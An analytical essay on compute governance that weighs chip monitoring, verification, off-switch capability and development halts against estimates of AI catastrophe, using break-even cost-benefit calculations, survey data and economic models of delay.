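# Justifying AI compute monitoring and development halts without extinction-risk estimates

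## The policies in question and the risk estimates usually behind them

Compute governance is the use of controls on computing power ("compute") to steer or limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the compute that trains and runs AI systems comes from specialised chips in data centres. Proposals range from a register of those chips to an international ban on training more capable systems. The most far-reaching proposals usually rest on the claim that advanced AI might kill everyone. Many people reject that claim or doubt that anyone can estimate its probability, but some of them still want governments to know who is running large AI systems and for what purpose. It is much less clear whether they have grounds to support the other proposals, including a halt to development.

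### Why governments can monitor compute

Developers build an AI model by training it: computers adjust the model's billions of internal numbers, its weights, until its outputs improve. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A run for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) needs thousands of specialised chips to perform them all, and few companies can make these chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) trace the supply chain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates around 90% of the advanced processors inside them. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines this work requires, and two or three companies dominate memory production. China is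 building its own supply chain, which reduces this concentration but does not eliminate it.

Compute is much easier to monitor than the other inputs to AI progress. Outsiders can detect a data centre with 100,000 chips from its size and power draw, whereas a better training algorithm can be shared in an email. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as about 10,000 H100-equivalents (a unit of computing power based on Nvidia's H100 chip). They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think finding sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Controlling compute is therefore a good way to control AI development as long as the worrying work needs a lot of it.

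### Four policies

Governments can do four different things with that handle, and the four differ a good deal in cost and intrusion.

Compute monitoring, the mildest of these policies, means tracking where AI chips are, who uses them and for what kind of work. A government can do this alone within its borders by requiring reports from chip sellers and data-centre operators and occasionally sending inspectors. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) see no technological hurdle to tracking shipments or inspecting data centres, but give their lowest readiness rating to hardware that would let authorities confirm a chip's location remotely.

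Verification means checking that another party is keeping to an agreed limit, so two governments have to negotiate the limit first. It may also bring people the owner has good reason to distrust, such as a rival state's inspectors, into a data centre.

Halt capability is the means to stop specified AI work if a government or group of states decides to. It requires a law under which someone can give the order, a technical way to stop the chips, and an institution able to make the decision. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose staff wrote both of the papers above, calls this an off switch. MIRI's Malo Bourgon conceded to a Canadian parliamentary committee that the name invites misunderstanding. In his testimony, available on openparliament.ca, he explained that building an off switch means being able to impose strict limits on the most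 powerful general systems if the political will exists, not shutting down all AI development.

A halt is the use of that capability: an enforced stop to specified training, research or deployment, for a fixed time or indefinitely.

Each step depends on the ones before it, since a government cannot switch off chips it has not located. But a country can take the earlier steps without taking the later ones. It could keep a register of chips for fifty years without stopping a training run, or have a working off switch and never use it. An argument that justifies one of the less demanding policies may therefore fall well short of justifying a halt.

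### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues have written a treaty text that contains all four. It aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks, until somebody knows how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto its decisions.

The draft sorts training runs by their total FLOP, a measure that existing laws also use. Governments would ban any run above 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the run's total FLOP. It would also need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, either of whom could refuse. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would not need approval. The ceiling for further training of existing models would be 10^23 FLOP.

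Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, which adds up to 10^22 FLOP in a week and 10^24 in two years. Someone with a small unmonitored stock could therefore carry out a training run large enough to require supervision, but would struggle to finish a banned one.

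Inspectors at the declared facilities could tell permitted work from prohibited training by installing tamper-proof cameras, measuring power use and network traffic, and rerunning a sample of the declared workloads to see whether the results match. If these methods did not give enough assurance, operators would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off.

The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is low enough that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, exceeded it about threefold. By Scher and colleagues' count, 50 to 100 existing models had already passed it. They chose a cautious number because nobody can tell in advance what scale of training produces a dangerous system. They also expect the ceiling to become less effective as algorithms improve. On the estimate they use, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor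 of three each year. After five years, a training run that once needed 10^24 FLOP would need about 4 × 10^21, which is below the point where monitoring begins. The draft therefore also restricts research into training methods, a step they call controversial and normally a bad idea.

The halt would last as long as the problem does, potentially decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would forgo beneficial AI capabilities, the United States would give up its technological lead, and industry and financial markets would take losses. They also acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that some of the halt's mechanisms could be used for authoritarian ends.

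These drawbacks come from different policies. The forgone benefits and the lost lead come from the halt. The leaks come from verification, and a country that only monitored its own chips would mostly avoid them. The authoritarian danger starts before any halt, with centralised infrastructure and the tracking of researchers, and it grows with the power to shut things down. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous in this respect, because between one and ten people might control an obedient superintelligence. That reply can persuade only readers who think superintelligence is realistic.

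### The extinction argument

The argument for accepting these drawbacks starts from the view of many experts that AI has around a 10% chance of causing human extinction. In the nuclear industry and many other fields, societies impose strict safeguards against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence (make it pursue the goals its makers intend), and Scher and colleagues do not trust licensing, defensive technology or a later pause to make up for that. On this argument, governments should therefore prevent anyone from building one until the alignment problem is solved.

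People at MIRI think the risk is higher than 10%. Its president, Nate Soares, calls the death of everyone "the most likely outcome" in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. The 10% figure is meant for readers who find that unbelievable, since it requires them to accept a much weaker claim.

On its own, however, the comparison with nuclear power supports only monitoring and verification. American regulators responded to the risk of meltdown by licensing the industry rather than stopping it for decades, and, as Scher and colleagues themselves point out, they keep two resident inspectors at every commercial plant. The argument for a halt also depends on the claim that nobody can make superintelligence safe under supervision, and a reader can accept the 10% figure while doubting that claim.

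### How far the estimates spread

Informed people disagree widely about the 10% figure. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In it, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" outcome if someone builds AI that can outperform humans at every task. With other wordings, the share was as high as 51%. A direct question in the same survey about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The gap between the two suggests that a minority gave very high estimates.

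AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, published its next round in September 2026. The median had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. These are the newest figures from a large survey of researchers, but they deserve some caution. Only one in ten invited researchers replied, and staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at academic venues, are probably underrepresented. The answers also date from December 2024, before any of today's frontier models existed.

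More recent forecasts cover events smaller than extinction. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 2% chance that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Much of the disagreement over risk may therefore be disagreement over how capable the systems will become. For a far smaller event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median superforecaster gave 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. The superforecasters' and experts' estimates are fairly close, which is some reason to think that the risks of lesser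 harms are easier to agree on.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of the probability of "doom" that range from under 0.01% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). It also warns that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean a permanent loss of human control.

In September 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, had written that he saw a greater than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within a decade. A note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk at about 50% with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years,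 assuming that governments do not regulate and companies do not slow down together. The three estimates cannot be compared directly because they differ in time frame and assumptions.

Other participants doubt that estimating the risk makes sense. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be open to disproof, which separates them from religious arguments. Even Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who considers 10% "not an unreasonable estimate", said that "nobody knows how to estimate it" in an interview covered by the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

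If a government defends a halt by citing a 10% risk of extinction, people who share LeCun's estimate or Khlaaf's doubts have no reason to support it. The number is also unstable. It doubled between two rounds of one survey, and a later round could halve it. Williams's figure raises a further problem because it is conditional on there being no regulation. If regulation worked, the risk estimate used to justify it would fall, and opponents could cite the lower estimate as grounds for repeal.

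People can agree on the risk and still disagree on policy. In the latest AI Impacts survey, half the researchers put the risk at 10% or more. Respondents also said which pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. According to Portfolio.hu, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

The difficulty is greater between states. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, observes that a country that doesn't believe in the danger may not even want a deal under which everyone slows down. An agreement led by the United States and China needs both countries, so it would fail if either government were unpersuaded.

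### What counts as a justification without extinction

Scher and colleagues at MIRI write that a halt is "primarily motivated by concerns about misalignment and AI takeover", but that it would also help against geopolitical instability, mass unemployment and the misuse of powerful systems. People who are not worried about misalignment might therefore still support a halt.

They give this large claim only a few sentences, and two of their other remarks count against it. They think humanity can probably survive these other risks, and that bans are not usually the best way to handle a dangerous technology. They make an exception for superintelligence because they consider it uniquely dangerous. A reader who rejects that exception is left with the general rule. For that reader, a halt of several decades has the same drawbacks as before, but must now be justified by preventing unemployment and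 misuse, which governments can address with less burdensome measures.

The concession is more convincing for the off switch than for the halt. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) separate the two and ask for the off switch first. They argue that building it "does not require that everybody agree with any particular assessment of the risks", and that the same tools would help against terrorism, the spread of dangerous capabilities and unauthorised use. They still prefer an eventual halt, and they admit that an off switch carries some risk of authoritarian abuse. But a sceptic could accept their case for the off switch without accepting the halt. Carlsmith is more guarded about the wider benefits. He guesses that counting AI's other dangers strengthens the overall case for restraint, but finds it unclear whether some forms of restraint would reduce or worsen the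 danger of concentrated power.

A justification that does not rely on extinction must still hold if the probability of extinction is zero, or if nobody states one. The first condition is stricter. A government that wants to stop terrorists from using AI to make a pathogen has a reason to monitor compute even if extinction is impossible. A government that wants the ability to halt AI development because it cannot tell how large the danger is does not state a probability, but its case would weaken if somebody proved that the probability was zero.

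An argument that leaves out extinction risk also has to leave out the risk of permanent disempowerment. The surveys cover both in a single question, and an argument that drops extinction but keeps a 10% chance of disempowerment is nearly the same argument. Leaving out both does not require believing that the risk is zero. Someone who puts it at 50% can also use the test to find out which policies they could defend to a colleague who puts it at 0.01%.

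The test also applies to each policy separately. For instance, evidence that smugglers are moving AI chips across borders would be a good reason to keep a register of chips but no reason to stop a training run.

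## How large a risk each policy needs

A government that leaves extinction out of its case can still compare what a policy costs with the losses it would prevent. The simplest version of this comparison has four quantities. Suppose a disaster would cost L dollars, and the chance of it happening in any given year is p. A policy costs C dollars a year and removes a fraction r of that chance, so an r of 10% would turn a yearly chance of 1% into 0.9%. On average the policy saves p × r × L dollars a year. It pays for itself if that saving is at least C, which happens when p reaches

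p = C / (r × L)

This is the break-even probability. People only need to judge whether the disaster is more likely than this threshold, not exactly how likely it is. Two people with very different estimates of p may both put it above the threshold for one policy but disagree about another.

Budgets give an estimate of C for monitoring, and growth forecasts give one for a halt. Past disasters can provide an estimate of L. Trials or accident records would provide r for an ordinary safety measure, but neither exists for policies on frontier AI.

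### A worked example

The COVID-19 pandemic gives a value for L. In *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus*, published in October 2020, Cutler and Summers (2020) estimated that the pandemic would cost the United States $16.1 trillion, or about 90% of a year's GDP. Lost output over the following decade made up $7.6 trillion of this. The rest was damage to health: $4.4 trillion for 625,000 deaths at $7 million each, $2.6 trillion for lasting illness among survivors, and $1.6 trillion for a year of extra anxiety and depression.

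This forecast assumed that the country would largely contain the virus by autumn 2021. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) puts the eventual American death toll at 1.3 million, and counting the deaths beyond the forecast at $7 million each would add almost $5 trillion. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) estimates a similar loss of $16.7 trillion for an AI disaster in which an orchestrated shutdown leads to decades of economic dislocation. It bases this estimate on the fall in world GDP during the first three years of the Great Depression. The match is a coincidence, since the pandemic figure covers American output and health while the AI figure covers only world output, but $16 trillion is a reasonable size for a very bad disaster that leaves nearly everyone alive.

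The remaining inputs are illustrative. Suppose monitoring costs $1 billion a year and removes 10% of the risk. It breaks even at an annual risk of $1 billion / (0.1 × $16,000 billion), or about 0.06%. A halt that costs $150 billion a year in lost output and removes half the risk breaks even at about 1.9%. If the lost output is $600 billion a year, the threshold is 7.5%.

The table shows how these results change with the inputs. The largest loss, $240 trillion, is roughly the value of a tenth of all American lives, using Cutler and Summers's figure of $7 million per life. "Never" means that the policy would cost more than it saved even if the disaster were certain.

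| Policy (all inputs illustrative) | Yearly cost | Risk removed | Break-even if L = $1 trillion | Break-even if L = $16 trillion | Break-even if L = $240 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | $1 billion | 10% | 1% | 0.06% | 0.004% |
| Monitoring, less effective | $1 billion | 1% | 10% | 0.6% | 0.04% |
| Monitoring with verification | $10 billion | 10% | 10% | 0.6% | 0.04% |
| Halt | $150 billion | 50% | 30% | 1.9% | 0.13% |
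| Halt, less effective | $150 billion | 10% | Never | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Costlier halt | $600 billion | 50% | Never | 7.5% | 0.5% |
| Costlier halt, less effective | $600 billion | 10% | Never | 37.5% | 2.5% |

Forecasts give some idea of which thresholds are demanding. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance of an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. If the chance is the same every year, that is about 4% a year. On the same assumption, the 2% to 10% forecast for a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity is between 0.03% and 0.14% a year. A $16 trillion loss is between these events in size, so its yearly chance should be between 0.03% and 4%.

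Monitoring passes across most of that range. The intermediate policy, monitoring with verification, passes if the chance is above 0.6%, which is plausible but far from certain. The costlier halt fails across the whole range, and the cheaper one passes only near the top, 4%. That figure is generous, because an accident that killed 50 people and did little other damage would count towards it.

If AI could cause a loss of only $100 billion, monitoring would be justified only if the yearly chance of that loss were at least 10%, more than twice the experts' figure. The case for monitoring therefore depends on AI being able to cause much larger losses.

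### What monitoring and a halt might cost

The $1 billion figure for monitoring is a guess, but existing proposals suggest it is the right order of magnitude. In a 2026 report, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre of AI expertise. The America First Policy Institute suggested $50–100 million. An earlier version of the Institute for Progress proposal would have paid for 184 staff. At the same cost per person, $1 billion would pay for about 2,200 people.

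The comparison is imperfect because CAISI would spend most of its time on AI models rather than on counting chips. Verification also needs equipment that does not exist yet. The Institute for Progress thinks an ideal cluster for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars, and notes that perhaps 50 people worldwide work on the technology. Inspecting every large data centre in two rival countries would cost far more than that. Neither budget covers what companies would spend on compliance or what they would lose if inspectors leaked their secrets. Still, there is a lot of room for error, since at an r of 10%, monitoring would have to cost $30 billion a year for its threshold to match the cheaper halt's.

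The ability to halt development probably costs more than monitoring, but it doesn't reduce output until someone uses it. This formula also leaves out part of its value, the gain from waiting for information.

The cost of a halt depends mainly on how much growth new AI systems would have produced. According to Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026), 1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion, so $150 billion is about half a percent. If new systems would have added half a percentage point to growth each year, a halt would forgo about $150 billion of output in its first year. In its fourth year it would forgo about $600 billion, because the economy would be missing four years of extra growth. In the tenth year the loss would be about $1.5 trillion and the threshold about 19%. The cheap halt and the costly one in the table could therefore be the same halt in different years. MIRI's draft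 treaty would keep its halt in place for decades if necessary.

Some economists consider much faster growth. In earlier work, Jones examined AI that raises growth to 10% a year, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) assumes 30%. If growth would otherwise be 2%, a halt in the 10% case forgoes about $2.5 trillion in its first year, and the threshold rises to about 31%. In the 30% case it forgoes almost $9 trillion. Halving the chance of a $16 trillion loss saves at most $8 trillion, so the halt would cost more than it saves even if the disaster were certain.

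These growth rates are assumptions, and combining them with a loss the size of COVID-19 would be misleading, because AI systems that could multiply economic growth could probably also do much more damage. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a risk five times as high for rapid progress as for slow progress. The benefits and harms of AI are both uncertain largely because nobody knows how capable the systems will be, so an analyst should raise or lower C and L together.

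The formula also treats every dollar as equally valuable, although an extra dollar matters less to someone who is already rich. *The Economics of p(doom)* accounts for this, and the acceptable risks are small despite the 30% growth. In one case, with a 0.003% chance of immediate extinction, developing AI is worthwhile only if the chance of extinction about 50 years later is below 1.2%. This result is about extinction and can't be applied directly to smaller disasters, but it suggests that adding up dollars overstates the loss from giving up very fast growth.

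### How much risk a policy removes

The hardest input to estimate is r. Cutler and Summers had an easier task in estimating the return on COVID-19 testing. They assumed that 100,000 tests would cost $6 million and find about 5,000 infected people. Some of those people would no longer be infectious, and about a quarter would not stay at home. Even so, they estimated that testing would prevent about 2,750 further infections, 14 deaths and 33 severe cases. They valued these benefits at $176 million, about 30 times the cost.

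All of that benefit came from people isolating after a positive result. Compute monitoring is similar, because a register of chips prevents nothing unless somebody acts on what it shows. An r of 10% depends on an official noticing an undeclared cluster, having the legal power to respond and using it. If any of these is missing, r is close to zero and no probability is high enough to justify the cost.

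In his model of spending on AI safety, Jones has to assume how effective the spending is. The share of the risk that money can eliminate ranges from 0 to 100% across the simulations, and the fraction of this share that a full year's GDP would eliminate ranges from 0 to 99%. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile in most of the simulations, and the average best amount is above 8%. In some, the best amount is zero, usually because the risk is low and the spending does little to reduce it. Jones is open about these assumptions, but the wide ranges reflect how little evidence there is. He also assumes that AI development continues, so his results support paying for safety measures but are of little use in judging a halt.

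A halt could even make r negative. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a rival six months behind it. Some domestic rules that slowed the leader made it less likely to cause a catastrophe but raised the risk for the world as a whole, because the rival could catch up when the systems were already very capable. The inputs are illustrative, but the mechanism is plausible, so a halt by one country may do harm without any benefit.

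The timing of a pause also matters, even when the developer has no rival. In an example in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an early pause reduces the chance of catastrophe by 4.72 percentage points. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the developer later progresses faster and spends less time in the most dangerous stages. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk instead, because the developer spends longer holding a system that is already dangerous. The benefit of the early pause depends on the assumption that danger rises only in proportion to the speed of progress.

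The paper's figures imply a starting risk of 75%, so even the early pause removes only about 6% of that risk. This share covers the whole period of development, so it does not translate exactly into a yearly r. But if r were 6% instead of 50%, the $150 billion halt would break even at a yearly risk of about 15% rather than 1.9%.

The 50% figure also leaves out the possibility that the risk could return when a halt ends. A strict worldwide halt might well remove half the yearly risk while it lasted, but the formula counts a disaster that the halt only postpones as one that it prevents. A temporary halt reduces the total risk only if something improves in the meantime, such as safety research or defences against misuse.

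### The case that a halt costs too much

Critics of AI regulation argue that its costs are disproportionate to the danger. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risks at present, because regulation would impede extraordinary benefits. Such critics also say that the threat is not imminent and that governments should discount it by how unlikely it is. The break-even test applies this discount. If disproportionate cost is a strong objection to a halt justified by extinction, it should be a stronger objection to one justified by a smaller loss.

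Counting medical benefits strengthens the objection. The $16 trillion includes deaths and illness, so a fair comparison has to include the lives that would be lost because of a halt. About 3 million Americans die each year. If a year's halt delayed treatments that would have saved 1% of them, 30,000 lives would be lost, or $210 billion at $7 million each. This is more than all the lost output in the cheaper halt, and adding it would raise the threshold from 1.9% to 4.5%.

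A missed year of progress can also keep costing money after the halt ends. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs a year of scientific progress against the risk of biological catastrophe, assumes that the year raises incomes by 0.25% in all future years. In today's American economy, that is about $78 billion a year, or $2.3 trillion over thirty years before discounting. If a one-year halt to frontier AI did as much lasting damage as stopping all science for a year, the halt would break even at a risk of about 29%.

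Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the medical argument furthest. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from diseases and ageing that Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. If building it has a chance x of killing everyone, life expectancy still rises if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means any x below about 97%.

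This argument matters even to a sceptic who doubts that superintelligence would let people live 1,400 years. Suppose it would add only 20 years, so that people have 60 years left instead of 40. The acceptable risk of killing everyone falls to 33%. Now suppose instead that superintelligence would certainly kill a tenth of humanity, but no more. Average remaining life expectancy would be 0.9 × 60, or 54 years, which is still more than 40. By this measure, a permanent halt would be a mistake unless the disaster killed more than a third of the population. This is probably the best argument that only extinction, or something close to it, could justify giving up superintelligence for good.

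Bostrom's argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* depends on the large assumptions that the medical benefits will arrive and reach most people, and that other kinds of research can't deliver them. An average also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Most people would object to a policy certain to kill hundreds of millions, even if the survivors lived longer. Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. In an online introduction to the paper, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says that the paper leaves out other important factors.

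Cost-benefit analysis may also be the wrong test. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein does not recommend it where there is a risk of catastrophic damage. He asks only that regulators choose the least costly way to achieve their ends. This rule favours monitoring over a halt wherever monitoring would be enough. But it does not help decide how much safety a government should aim for, and supporters of a halt usually think monitoring would not be enough.

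### Shorter and narrower halts

Most of these drawbacks apply to a long, general halt. The comparison between 40 and 1,400 years covers only two options, building superintelligence immediately or never building it. When Bostrom includes the option of waiting while safety improves, the best delay is usually a single-digit number of years. If the initial risk is low, the best delay is typically zero, or a couple of months if safety research is advancing exceptionally fast. Longer delays make sense if the risk is very high and safety improves slowly. In many cases, Bostrom prefers developing the system quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

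A short halt may also cost less than its length suggests. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a developer that pauses for some months is delayed by less than the length of the pause, because it has more chips when it resumes. It could not catch up this way under a treaty that also limited the supply of chips. Catching up also leaves less extra time for safety research.

Another way to reduce the cost is to stop only the most dangerous work. The Institute for Progress focuses mainly on automated AI research, in which AI systems develop further AI systems. It proposes that experts identify which of this research is likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for it. If developers crossed a threshold, governments would encourage them to move their staff and chips to safety research, defences or wider use of existing AI. Fist and Khan, two of the institute's researchers, call slowing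 frontier AI "a drastic step", but argue that such a limit need not slow innovation overall. People could still use current models to discover drugs or write software. The lost output would then be whatever the restricted research would have added beyond these other uses.

Narrowing a halt lowers its break-even probability only if the cost falls proportionally more than the benefit. Suppose, again for illustration, that a narrow halt costs $15 billion a year instead of $150 billion. If it removes 20% of the risk, it breaks even at about 0.5%, close to the figure for monitoring with verification. If it removes only 5%, it breaks even at 1.9%, the same as the general halt. The break-even probability therefore depends on whether the dangerous research is a small, identifiable part of AI development. The Institute for Progress admits that the thresholds would need careful analysis. It also warns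 that, without better verification technology, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

A short or narrow halt is therefore much easier to defend without appealing to extinction risk than the halt in MIRI's treaty, but defending it still requires evidence about r that nobody has yet.

### When the worst case decides the average

So far L has been a single number, but disasters vary in size, and a policy that prevents small ones may also prevent large ones. The total saving is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. This calculation causes trouble if very large losses are not rare enough.

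If a disaster ten times as large is a tenth as likely, then every size class, such as $100 billion to $1 trillion or $1 trillion to $10 trillion, contributes equally to the average loss. If it is a fifth as likely, each class contributes twice as much as the one below it. Statisticians call such losses heavy-tailed. In both cases the average would be infinite if there were no largest possible loss, so the maximum the analyst chooses has a large effect on the answer.

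For AI, the natural maximum loss is extinction. *The Loss of Control Playbook* cites the American judge Richard Posner's estimate of that loss, $600 trillion. If a $16 trillion disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, a halt that removes half of that risk saves an average of $80 billion a year, which is not enough to cover a cost of $150 billion. If there is also a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction and the halt removes half of that risk too, it saves another $300 billion, bringing the total well above the cost. A yearly chance of extinction of about 0.023%, or 1 in 4,300, would be enough for the savings to cover the cost.

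The $600 trillion figure is very uncertain. It is about $75,000 for each person alive, whereas Cutler and Summers used $7 million for an American life. At their value, the American population alone would be worth about $2,400 trillion, and an even smaller chance of extinction would be enough to justify a halt. A supporter of a halt could therefore present the case as an ordinary argument about expected losses even though almost all of the expected loss came from extinction.

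Setting and stating a maximum loss below extinction avoids this. At a maximum of $16 trillion, the cheaper halt needs a yearly chance of 1.9%. At $240 trillion, the loss if a tenth of the population dies, it needs only 0.13%. The experts forecast a 0.14% yearly chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity or more if AI progress is rapid, and 0.03% if it is slow. The halt would just be justified in the rapid case, but that forecast includes the chance of extinction, and without that part the halt might not be. Monitoring needs only 0.004%, so it would be justified in either case unless extinction made up nearly all of the forecast.

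In this kind of calculation, extinction matters only for the number of people it kills, unless the analyst also counts future generations. Jones's main calculation leaves them out. It values a 1% chance of death for an American at $100,000, whether the cause is a 1% chance that everyone dies or a 10% chance that a tenth of the population does. Someone who thinks extinction is science fiction but takes an engineered pandemic seriously could therefore accept much of Jones's case for spending on safety. They might also accept a halt if it would prevent enough of those deaths, but to be justified this way, it would have to reduce the risk more cheaply than better pandemic defences would.

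## The value of being able to halt before deciding to

The break-even formula compares adopting a policy now with never adopting it. A government can also wait, learn more and then decide. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that waiting has a value of its own when only one of the choices is permanent and more information is expected.

Suppose a dam would be worth $100 million, and the valley it would flood is equally likely to be worth nothing or $180 million as wilderness, an average of $90 million. A government that had to make a final decision today would build the dam. If it will learn the valley's true worth next year, it can wait, then build the dam only if the valley turns out to be worthless. Waiting is worth $140 million on average, which is $40 million more than building now, minus the cost of a year without the dam. The $40 million is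 the option value, and it disappears if the government will learn nothing new, would build whatever it learned, or could cheaply take the dam down again.

Applied to AI, this reasoning seems to favor a halt, or at least slower development, because nobody can recall a model once other people have copies of its weights. But delay also has permanent effects, since some patients die waiting for a treatment. An off switch also keeps the choice open, by letting development continue while the government pays for the means to stop it. Whether that is better than halting or slowing down depends on how people learn about the danger and how much they can still undo once they have.

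### When delay pays

Two economists at MIT, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, in which case a disaster arrives at an unpredictable moment. Damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become by then, and some sectors cannot switch back. Until a disaster happens, each quiet year makes people more confident that none is coming. A sector should switch once

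gain from switching now > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck

Here μ is the current belief that the technology is harmful, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if the technology is harmful, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The loss covers all later years, discounted to the present.

Acemoglu and Lensman start μ, the probability that the technology will eventually cause a disaster, at 20%. They set the expected wait for a disaster at 20 years and assume that half the sectors using the technology would be stuck with damage of one to five times their output. Under these assumptions, μ falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. The best path reaches full adoption in about 40 years if the technology raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, and in almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

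A better technology should spread more slowly, odd as that seems, for two reasons. The potential damage grows with the technology's abilities. Also, when future output is growing almost as fast as people discount it, a short delay sacrifices little compared with the value of all the output still to come.

The 20% starting value for μ is awkward for a case that avoids extinction-risk estimates, because Acemoglu and Lensman got it by doubling a survey's median estimate of existential risk to allow for lesser harms. Their argument doesn't depend on that value, though. If μ starts at 5%, the same formula still gives about 24 years to full adoption.

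The pace of adoption depends much more on η. If every sector could switch back, the right-hand side would be zero and a sector should adopt the technology as soon as it was more productive. Cutting η from 50% to 10%, with μ back at 20%, shortens the time to full adoption from roughly 40 years to about 22. A working off switch would lower η for uses of AI that run in monitored data centres, so in this model being able to stop AI is a reason to adopt it faster. The switch would do less about harms that continue after the software is turned off. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

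The case for delay also weakens if the damage would be small compared with what the technology produces. Adoption should still be gradual in that case, but it should be quicker when growth is faster. Faster adoption may also be best if regulation can prevent misuse directly.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, questions the assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model that people learn about harms as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, where people discover harms only by using the technology.

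Suppose that in each of two periods AI brings a benefit of 1 and, if it is harmful, damage of 3. A government that learns nothing should adopt it only if the chance of harm, μ, is below a third. But suppose a period of full use reveals whether AI is harmful, and the government can then withdraw it. Adoption is now worth 1 − 3μ in the first period and 1 − μ in the second, so the total is positive if μ is below a half. A government that puts the chance of harm at 40% should therefore adopt AI to learn whether it is harmful.

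The table gives Gans's results for how the prospect of learning changes first-period adoption. An optimistic government is one that would expect a net benefit from AI even if it learned nothing.

| How the government learns | It can withdraw AI later | It cannot withdraw AI later |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Slower if optimistic; can be faster if pessimistic |
| In the lab | No change | Slower if optimistic; no change if pessimistic |

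Delaying to learn makes sense only in the right-hand column. In a newspaper commentary, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends more small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage, instead of a pause in development. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) reach a similar policy in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. A regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or require a restricted trial. After a trial, it either releases the system or withdraws it.

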